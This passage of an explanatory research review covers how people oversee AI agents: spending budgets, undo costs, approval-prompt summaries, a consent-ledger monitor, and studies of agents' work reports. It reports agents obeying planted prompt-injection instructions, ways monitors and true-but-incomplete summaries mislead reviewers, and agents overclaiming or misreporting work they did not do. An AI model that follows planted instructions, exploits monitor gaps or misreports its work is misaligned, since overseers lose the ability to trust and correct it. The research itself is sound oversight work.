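The budget let through all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those during the rush. Afterwards, routine purchases had to wait for the next period because the rush had used up the account. When one workflow misbehaved, a well-behaved one could complete 48% of its purchases under a shared budget and 89% when each workflow had its own.

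The budget resets each period, which creates the same weakness as a baseline reset. When the researchers spread a series of purchases over three periods, the budget let 72% of them through. An agent that deliberately spreads out its spending, or one whose spending drifts upwards, can use its full allowance every period without triggering a refusal. To catch this, a company needs a second budget that covers the whole project.

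### Pricing actions that fail together

The account guarantees only that total charges stay within the limit. Real losses stay within it only if the charges are accurate, and in the simulation several kinds of error made the charges differ from the real losses.

| Condition | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, with recovery as expected | 0% |
| Charges set at half the correct level | 32% |
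| Final payments wrongly classed as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event that cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, with charges corrected after five time steps | 39% |

The shared event is the hardest to deal with. At a charge of 52%, a full account of $250,000 allows purchases worth about $481,000. If the company recovers 75% of that, it loses about $120,000. If the event that made all the agents buy also makes suppliers unwilling to give refunds, and recovery falls to 25%, the company loses about $361,000, even though the total in the account is still within the limit.

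Raising the charges during the event helps only if the software detects the event almost at once, because most of the purchases happen early. Correcting them after ten steps of a 50-step rush was no better than not correcting them at all. Setting every charge high enough for the worst case would avoid the problem but block useful work. When the researchers set charges at four times the correct level, the agents completed only 5% by value of the purchases they proposed. The researchers still recommend erring towards high charges, because people notice refused work and may not notice an account that understates its losses.

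Charging each action by a percentile of its loss can also understate the combined risk when the actions are independent. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. It loses nothing 96% of the time, so the charge at 95% confidence is zero. Two such actions have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so the 95% figure for the pair is $100,000, but the two charges still add up to zero. An agent could take any number of these actions without using any of its budget.

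Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their measure can fail to add up properly and mention *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, as an alternative. In this example, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $80,000 per action, so the account would fill up quickly. But this would not solve the problem of the shared event, because the charge for each action would still come from a forecast that left the event out.

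Shared causes seem to be common among agents. The researchers examined recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker plants an instruction where agents will read it. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same planted instruction took the same kind of outside action, even though their users had given them different tasks. Those agents worked in separate test runs, but in a company they would all have been drawing on one account.

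### The value of waiting

Economists have a reason to treat irreversible actions differently even when their average result is good. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. An owner who waits may learn more about what the land is worth and can still develop it later, but one who develops it now cannot use anything they learn afterwards. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*.

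Suppose an agent proposes an irreversible action that will yield either +20 or −14, with equal chances. Acting now yields 3 on average:

½ × 20 + ½ × (−14) = 3

Waiting costs 1 and reveals which result the action would have. If the answer is +20, the agent goes ahead. If it is −14, the agent does nothing and avoids the loss:

½ × 20 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 9

An agent that acts whenever the average result is positive would act now and give up 6. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this net gain from the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Waiting and then acting without learning would yield 3 − 1 = 2, so the quasi-option value is 9 − 2 = 7.

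The result changes if someone can undo the action. Suppose the agent acts now, sees the result at once, and can completely reverse a bad one with a loss of u. Acting now then has an expected value of ½ × 20 − ½ × u. That is more than 9 whenever u is less than 2, in which case the agent should act without waiting. This supports letting agents freely take actions they can reverse with little loss and pausing them before other actions.

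Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. But some information comes only from acting. For example, a company may not find out whether customers like a new price until it starts charging that price. In such cases, a small trial is more useful than a delay.

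The value of an approval prompt also depends on what the reviewer can find out. If the reviewer approves without reading, waiting yields 2, which is worse than acting at once. If the reviewer instead judges good and bad actions correctly with the same probability q, and blocks those they think are bad, waiting yields ½ × 20q − ½ × 14(1 − q) − 1. This exceeds 3 only when q is above about 65%. A misleading summary could push a reviewer's accuracy below that level, and acting at once would then be better than asking for approval.

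### Many small reversals

An action may be reversible in principle but too expensive to undo. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore measure the cost of returning to the state before an action. In their example, a shopping agent orders the item in its cart. Returning an item costs 10, and every other action costs 1. If the order has not shipped, restoring the cart means cancelling the order, searching for the item and adding it again, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 12.

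Even a cost of 12 is not guaranteed, because the item may sell out before the agent can add it to the cart again. The agent would then have to keep searching, with no upper limit on the cost. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish the lowest cost at which an agent could undo an action from a cost within which it is certain to undo it. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action it cannot be certain of undoing at an acceptable cost. Under that rule, the agent could fill a cart by itself but would have to ask before placing an order.

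A limit on the effort needed to undo each action has the same weakness as the 10% rule in the spending example, because it measures each action from the state just before it. Suppose an agent reorganizes a company's files in 2,000 steps, each of which takes a person one minute to undo. Every step is restorable, so a gate based on the reversibility classes need not stop any of them, but undoing them all would take more than 33 hours. If the company instead limited the total undo time to eight hours, the agent would have to stop for review after 480 steps.

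Restoring a full copy of the original files would undo all 2,000 steps at once, but it would also erase whatever colleagues had done since the copy was made, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file test. The longer the agent works alongside people, the less useful the copy becomes for undoing the agent's changes, although an auditor still needs it as a baseline.

Undo periods also expire. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a volume deleted on Monday morning is gone by Wednesday morning. An auditor who checks every Friday would find out too late. If the agent deleted a volume at a random time in the week, the weekly audit would have a five in seven chance of coming too late. To rely on an undo period, a company has to audit at intervals shorter than that period.

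### The cost of holding an agent back

In the example with +20 and −14, waiting is better only if the delay loses less than 7, and some delays lose more. For example, an agent that has to wait for approval before blocking a stolen payment card may give the thief time to empty the account, and that loss can be as irreversible as a bad action. The OECD similarly points out that a public policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it prevents.

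*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) measured how a strict limit on irreversible actions affects ordinary work. Its gate searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the proposed action if the score is below 0.80. The gate was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped weaker models most, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score on the airline tasks from 0.29 to 0.47, but it cut gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks from 0.46 to 0.21.

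The scores measure whether the agent completed the customer's request, not how much harm the gate prevented, so they cannot show whether the gate was worth using. They do suggest that refusing every action without a good undo sequence is too broad a rule, because a customer who asks for an exchange wants the agent to make a change that may be hard to reverse.

Changing the tool can be less disruptive than stopping the agent. Railway's delayed deletion, for example, lets the agent continue immediately while the data remains recoverable for two days. Zhai and colleagues likewise argue that better planning cannot remove the burden of undoing an action already taken, and that only changing the tools or the order of the work can. Delayed deletion is unsuitable when data must be gone at once, as when a file contains a leaked password.

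### Messages that people have read

Because a backup cannot make people forget what they have read, Waghmare and Sufi put any action meant to deliver content to outsiders in class R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. They do not let a company lower the class by saving a copy first. Zhai and colleagues, however, treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* similarly treats an erroneous notification as something a cancellation message can correct.

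Whether a sent email can be corrected depends on the message. If an agent sends the wrong time for a meeting, a second email fixes the problem for anyone who reads it before the meeting. If it sends one customer's medical records to another, a second email can't undo the disclosure. A gate that classifies actions only by tool name must treat both emails the same way, so it will either interrupt people over meeting times or let the medical records through. To tell them apart, the gate would need to examine the content and the recipient, which is harder to do with fixed rules.

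An agent's actions can also trigger messages that it did not set out to send. Changing a shared calendar, for example, may automatically notify 40 people. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the action's class depends on whether someone can restore the calendar, and the notifications do not raise it. However, someone who reads "meeting cancelled" may book a flight within ten minutes, and restoring the calendar will not refund the ticket. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes would let a person stop a mistaken one before anyone reads it, but only if that person looked at it in time and knew enough about the agent's earlier actions to recognize the mistake.

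## Approval prompts that summarise what an agent has done

A reviewer can read the full record of what an agent has done, but few people have time to read hundreds of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested shorter accounts in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible actions, but the studies tested people's ability to tell from the record that the agent has made a mistake, which any approval depends on.

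### Mistakes in a list of steps

Magentic-UI's usual display lists each action with an explanation, next to screenshots of the browser. Users can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. In the opening study, participants ran three set tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online order went wrong, compared with ten of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

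In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching. In the pizza attempt that went wrong, the record listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, though the cart held only two.

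Participants found the record long and repetitive. Some also changed their idea of a good result after seeing what the agent had produced. One wanted all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, got five of the six, and decided that was probably good enough. That may be sensible, but a reviewer who adjusts the goal to fit the agent's output is judging the work against a new baseline instead of the original one.

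### Three shorter summaries

For the next study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and showed them next to the full record of a finished run:

- The *flowchart* showed the main actions as boxes in order.
- The *citation* summary justified the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed, and the assumptions the agent had made.

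| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. People also spent longer on the specification.

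Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable process shows only that the agent had a sensible plan. A flowchart box labeled "look up ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on the aquarium's website or guessed it. Evidence in the summary had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary gave support for every criterion they could think of.

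The specification left out the process, so participants using it said they lost track of how the agent had reached its answer. They went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The final interface combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

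Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second saving gives a g of −0.65.

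| Outcome | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With only 12 people, the intervals are wide. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes it.

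The new interface was quicker but no better at stopping bad results. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

The new interface also made participants' confidence less informative. With the ordinary record, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a low rating was a reason to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82.

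The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement was ticked even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, and many did. That may have hidden a difference that would appear among people with less time.

People can also be confident and wrong without a summary. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of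 5.

The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had dealt with the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. A company might therefore treat very quick approvals as a warning sign, even when the reviewers say they are confident.

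### What approval prompts leave out

Commercial agents often show reviewers much less than Magentic-UI does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt the user often or to rely on an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts ranging from a bare "Allow this action?" to a summary that the user can expand.

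Many approval prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of 290 incident reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

People who set permission rules in advance still need good approval prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the prompt. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, and people had approved 133 of them when asked.

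### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Even an approval prompt that explains an action's immediate effect can leave out the history that makes the action unacceptable. In the main example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in one vendor's note. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

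A reviewer can recognize this cumulative violation only by relating the request to earlier steps. A *local violation* is evident from the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out. The paper proposes an approval interface, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*, for both kinds of violation.

A recorder that the agent cannot alter logs each tool call with its actual inputs and effects, ignoring the agent's own description. From these events, a monitor keeps the lineage of every file. If the agent writes a new file after reading inputs 1 to k, the rule is:

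lineage(new file) ⊇ lineage(input 1) ∪ … ∪ lineage(input k)

The new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, including inputs from which the agent copied nothing. Renaming report.csv or converting it to another format therefore leaves the raw invoices in its history.

The rule is deliberately cautious, and knowing which data a file came from would not be enough to decide the invoice case. A legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, because the agent has to add them up. The monitor must therefore check both the file's sources and how the agent made it against the restriction.

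Before an important action, the monitor works out its combined effect and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Unknown*, if the record is too incomplete to assess the action.
- *Violation*, if the record is complete and the effect would break the user's restriction.
- *Allowed*, in all other cases.

The monitor first checks that records are complete, so that it does not treat a missing one as evidence of safety. An automatic gate can use the monitor's verdicts to block actions, but the reviewer does not see them. The approval screen follows four design principles instead.

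1. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer does not have to rely on memory.
2. It identifies the exact tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of them change after approval.
3. It combines the action and its relevant history in one statement of the consequence.
4. It links each claim to the recorded events behind it and marks any gaps in the evidence.

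In the invoice example, the reviewer reads in the statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The original instruction, "summary totals only", appears on the same screen, and the reviewer has to notice that the two conflict.

### More information or better organization

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's restriction.

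The *conventional prompt* briefly described the action. The *exact-action prompt* added the precise inputs, such as the file and the recipient. The *chronological log* added the user's restriction and every recorded event in time order. The *consent ledger* contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
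|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact-action prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The additional information in the log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt. Organizing the same information differently reduced them by a further 8.3 points, just over a quarter of the total reduction.

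After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger's organization reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger is therefore probably better than the log, but a study with 20 people per interface cannot rule out that it makes no difference.

Even the larger gain from information is hard to interpret, because the log added both the history and the user's restriction. Some of the improvement may have come from reminding people what the user had forbidden. The volunteers were also reviewing requests made for someone else. A user who had written "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it, and so gain less from seeing it again.

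Organization made the median decision about five seconds faster than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. Workload ratings were almost the same for the two interfaces and much higher than for the conventional prompt.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better with the ledger. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 for the ledger and 0.164 for the log, where lower is better. In the Magentic-UI study, by contrast, the new summary raised confidence most when people were wrong. The results may differ because the ledger's statements were correct by design, whereas Magentic-UI's checklists repeated the agent's mistakes. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

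The ledger's advantage over the log was about the same for both types of violation. Unsafe approvals fell from 29 out of 80 with the log to 22 with the ledger for cumulative violations, and from 10 out of 40 to 7 for local ones. Recognising a local violation does not require any history, so part of the benefit may come from a clearer screen rather than from connecting earlier steps to the present request.

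When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface, so there was no improvement. The researchers suggest that a single sentence may compress a long chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. This result is relevant to incremental drift, but it is only tentative because the groups of scenarios are small and overlap.

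The study's scenarios had at most 12 steps, and none included a long run of small, similar approvals like the 52 increases in the spending limit. A ledger for that case would need to track a running total as well as the ancestry of files.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, found some benefit from organizing evidence for AI reviewers. Their method groups recorded events by task and links each request to the actions and responses that followed. In a test on 100 real coding sessions, eight models looked for decisions that the user should check, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Seven of the eight models scored higher at identifying these decisions with the organized evidence than with the original record, but the best score was only about 0.52 out of 1.

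### The cost to legitimate work

Reviewers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the ledger than with the log. The adjusted difference was 1.7 points, with an interval from 10.9 points fewer to 7.5 more.

Even a small difference could matter if violations are rare. If one request in 100 is unsafe and approval rates match those in the study, reviewers using the ledger would approve about eight fewer unsafe requests per 10,000 than reviewers using the log. They would also refuse about 165 more legitimate requests, or roughly 20 for each unsafe approval prevented.

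The approval rates would probably change in practice. The researchers expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, because people stop reading requests closely after seeing many harmless ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system should not treat them as evidence of what the user wants. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed, which none of the consent ledger's four principles requires.

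### Testing the monitor without people

The user study supplied correct statements of the consequences. In real use, the monitor would have to work them out, so the researchers tested the monitor separately. At 120 points where the next action would break the user's restriction, it raised an alert 107 times (89.2%), missed seven violations and returned "unknown" six times. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. At 120 matching points where the action was legitimate, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

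The researchers then used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. With Llama-3.1-8B, runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With Qwen3-8B, runs with unsafe effects fell from 58 to 7, and completed tasks from 110 to 106. Both models are small and older, and the runs repeated 24 pairs of scenarios, so the rates may not carry over to other agents or tasks.

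Taking parts out of the monitor, or withholding some of its records, showed how much each contributed. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | False alerts, out of 120 | Runs with unsafe effects, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 60.0% | 6 | 18 |
| No cumulative state | 20.0% | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 37.5% | 15 | 27 |
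| Some records missing | 63.8% | 8 | 8 |

The *cumulative state* is the running record of files, recipients and permissions that the monitor updates after each event. Without it, the monitor missed four out of five cumulative violations. This test is stronger evidence for keeping a history than the user study is, because it removes only the history and leaves the rest of the monitor unchanged.

Without the restriction, the monitor could only warn about actions that look sensitive in general, and it missed more violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

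When records were missing, detection fell sharply but unsafe effects barely rose, because the gate also blocked every unknown case. This reduced completion of legitimate work to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the complete monitor. Missing records could be common outside a test. For example, if an agent runs a script and the recorder does not capture which files the script reads, the monitor cannot trace the ancestry of what the script writes. The researchers suggest sending such cases to a person with the missing evidence clearly identified, but they did not test this.

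### Summaries that are wrong

The researchers warn that an incorrect but confident summary could cause the overreliance that the ledger is meant to prevent. A busy reviewer has less reason to open the log when the prompt states the consequence clearly.

The monitor's errors could cancel the ledger's small advantage. In the user study, people approved 27.5% of cumulative violations with the ledger and 36.3% with the log. In its own test, the monitor failed to flag 13.8% of cumulative violations. In the worst case, reviewers would take the absence of a clear warning as reassurance and approve all of those. The ledger's overall approval rate for violations would be about 37%, slightly worse than the log's.

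A false statement is easier to catch than an omission. If a prompt falsely described report.csv as containing only totals, a reviewer could follow the link to the event that created the file and see that the agent had copied raw rows. But if the prompt described the file as containing reconciled invoices for September, and linked to events proving it, every claim would be true and no link would lead the reviewer to the raw rows. Marking gaps in the evidence helps only if the monitor knows that something is missing. In this case, the reviewer's best protection would be the restriction at the top of the screen, because it might prompt them to ask whether the file contained anything besides totals.

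The user study did not include wrong summaries, and the researchers call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete ones. The closest evidence about people comes from a medical study, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and a similar share of the omissions. This suggests that expertise alone does not make people reliable at spotting faults in fluent text, although a message to a patient differs from an account of an agent's actions.

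Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers more directly in *Beyond Accuracy*, asking five models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations. Some bad recommendations came with a false account of how an assistant had verified the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. The reviewers still rejected nearly all of the bad recommendations. However, longer accounts of the checking made some models reject more good recommendations, and one model's rejection rate for these rose from 58% to 96%.

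Chen and colleagues tested false claims only where contrary evidence was available, since a customer review that exposed the fault was always on the screen. A trajectory summary is most dangerous when it leaves such evidence out, a case this study did not cover. People may not do as well as these models even when the evidence is available. In the last Magentic-UI study, participants had the full record and a web browser but still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

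A recorder outside the agent's control, such as the one the consent ledger uses, protects reviewers from agents that report work they have not done, but not from gaps in the record.

A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a prompt with a known fault, with the action disabled, and counting how many people approve it. The exercise is unlikely to keep them alert for long. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single trouble-free task came in between.

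## Agents' own reports of their work

The recorder behind the consent ledger does not use the agent's description of what it did. Developers often rely instead on the agent's closing message and a few spot checks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A short report has to leave out most actions, so its value to a reviewer depends on whether its claims are true and cover what the reviewer needs to know.

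### Files that agents claimed to have read

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied *overclaiming*, in which an agent reports work that its own record shows it did not do. They gave agents folders of files to review and asked for a short brief that included how the agent had scoped its review. The five tasks ranged from a security audit of 100 files to planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Nothing obstructed the agents, and the files for each task fitted within the context window of every commercial model tested.

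Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. For each of the 1,140 runs, a program counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the output of a tool call. This is a lenient test, since one line of a long file is enough. For runs with unopened files, a judge model compared the agent's report with the list of those files and chose one of three labels:

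- *Admission*, if the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
- *Omission*, if it left the gap unmentioned.
- *Explicit overclaim*, if it falsely claimed to have read everything.

Smyth and colleagues count the last two as misleading. They had the judge label each of these runs eight times, and all eight labels agreed for 91% of the runs.

Agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these 774 incomplete runs, agents explicitly claimed to have done more than they had. They left out the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports, either overclaims or omissions, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

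In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. A true report can also mislead. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave a better report in one of its proof reviews, stating that it had read 74 proofs line by line and naming 113 unread ones as the main gap.

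These rates apply only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### Overclaiming and missed defects

The researchers planted 15 defects across the five tasks, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They then checked which defects each agent reported.

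| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file opened | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The false claim did not necessarily make the work worse, since an agent that skips files will miss defects whatever it reports. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most, but their users had a reason to look further. Of the 1,702 missed defects in the table, 993 (58%) were in incomplete reviews where the agent did not admit the gaps.

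An agent's claim to have opened every file gives limited assurance even when it is true, because agents still missed nearly a third of the defects in runs where they opened every file. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Reading the faulty line was not always enough either. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs it restated the step in its correct form and certified the proof as sound.

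In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to share the reading with subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 out of 600 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183.

### False claims in everyday coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work instead of set tasks. Its cases come from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. The paper sorts 339 claims by agents into four categories. In each case, a user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted the problem or corrected the claim.

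| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported that all changes were in place, but had updated only one of the controls that needed changing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
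| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up a challenged claim.

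Cases that begin with a complaint leave out the problems users did not notice, so they cannot show how common such problems are. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled another 435 reports and checked them against the session records. They found at least one *unfaithful* claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), meaning a claim that the records contradict or that goes beyond what the records establish. Some of these claims may still have been true.

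They also built FaithDetector, which gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the work that preceded it, and instructions based on the four categories. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alerts were correct. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alerts were correct. These rates imply that about 484 claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and raised about 42 false alarms. The test excluded claims that could not be settled from the records, which are likely to be the hardest for an auditor too.

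A model used as a checker can also accept far too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether session logs supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 67% as supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%.

### Signals inside the model

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tried to detect false reports from a model's internal activity. They define *completion unfaithfulness* by comparing two yes-or-no judgments, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

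task completed according to the record < task completed according to the report

A report is unfaithful under this definition only when the record shows that the task was not completed (0) and the agent reports that it was (1). An agent that fails and admits the failure is faithful, but one that cannot open the required file and uses another source without disclosing it is unfaithful. Because the definition treats completion as all or nothing, it does not cover a wrong detail in the report of a finished task, which Yang and colleagues would count.

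The detector is a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it works. It combines the numbers from the first step, the last few steps and the final report. The researchers trained it on three small open models, using some tasks that worked normally and others made impossible by missing files or broken tools.

The probe gave a randomly chosen unfaithful run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one 91% to 93% of the time across the three models. The best AI judge that read the agent's output did so 83% to 84% of the time, but the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are well behind current models. The probe's task may also have been easier than it appears, because all successfully completed tasks counted as faithful. The probe could therefore score well partly by recognizing that a task had gone wrong,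 without detecting anything about the report.

The probe can raise an alert before the agent writes its report, and the harness can then ask the agent to review its evidence. Across two of the models and three kinds of prompt, this lowered the rate of unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 73.6% to 16.4%. Asking the same model to be honest about failures lowered the rate to 33.1% without the probe and 9.8% with it. Companies that rent a closed model usually can't read the model's internal activity, so for many users the honesty instruction is the only one of these measures available.

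### Omission, error and deliberate misstatement

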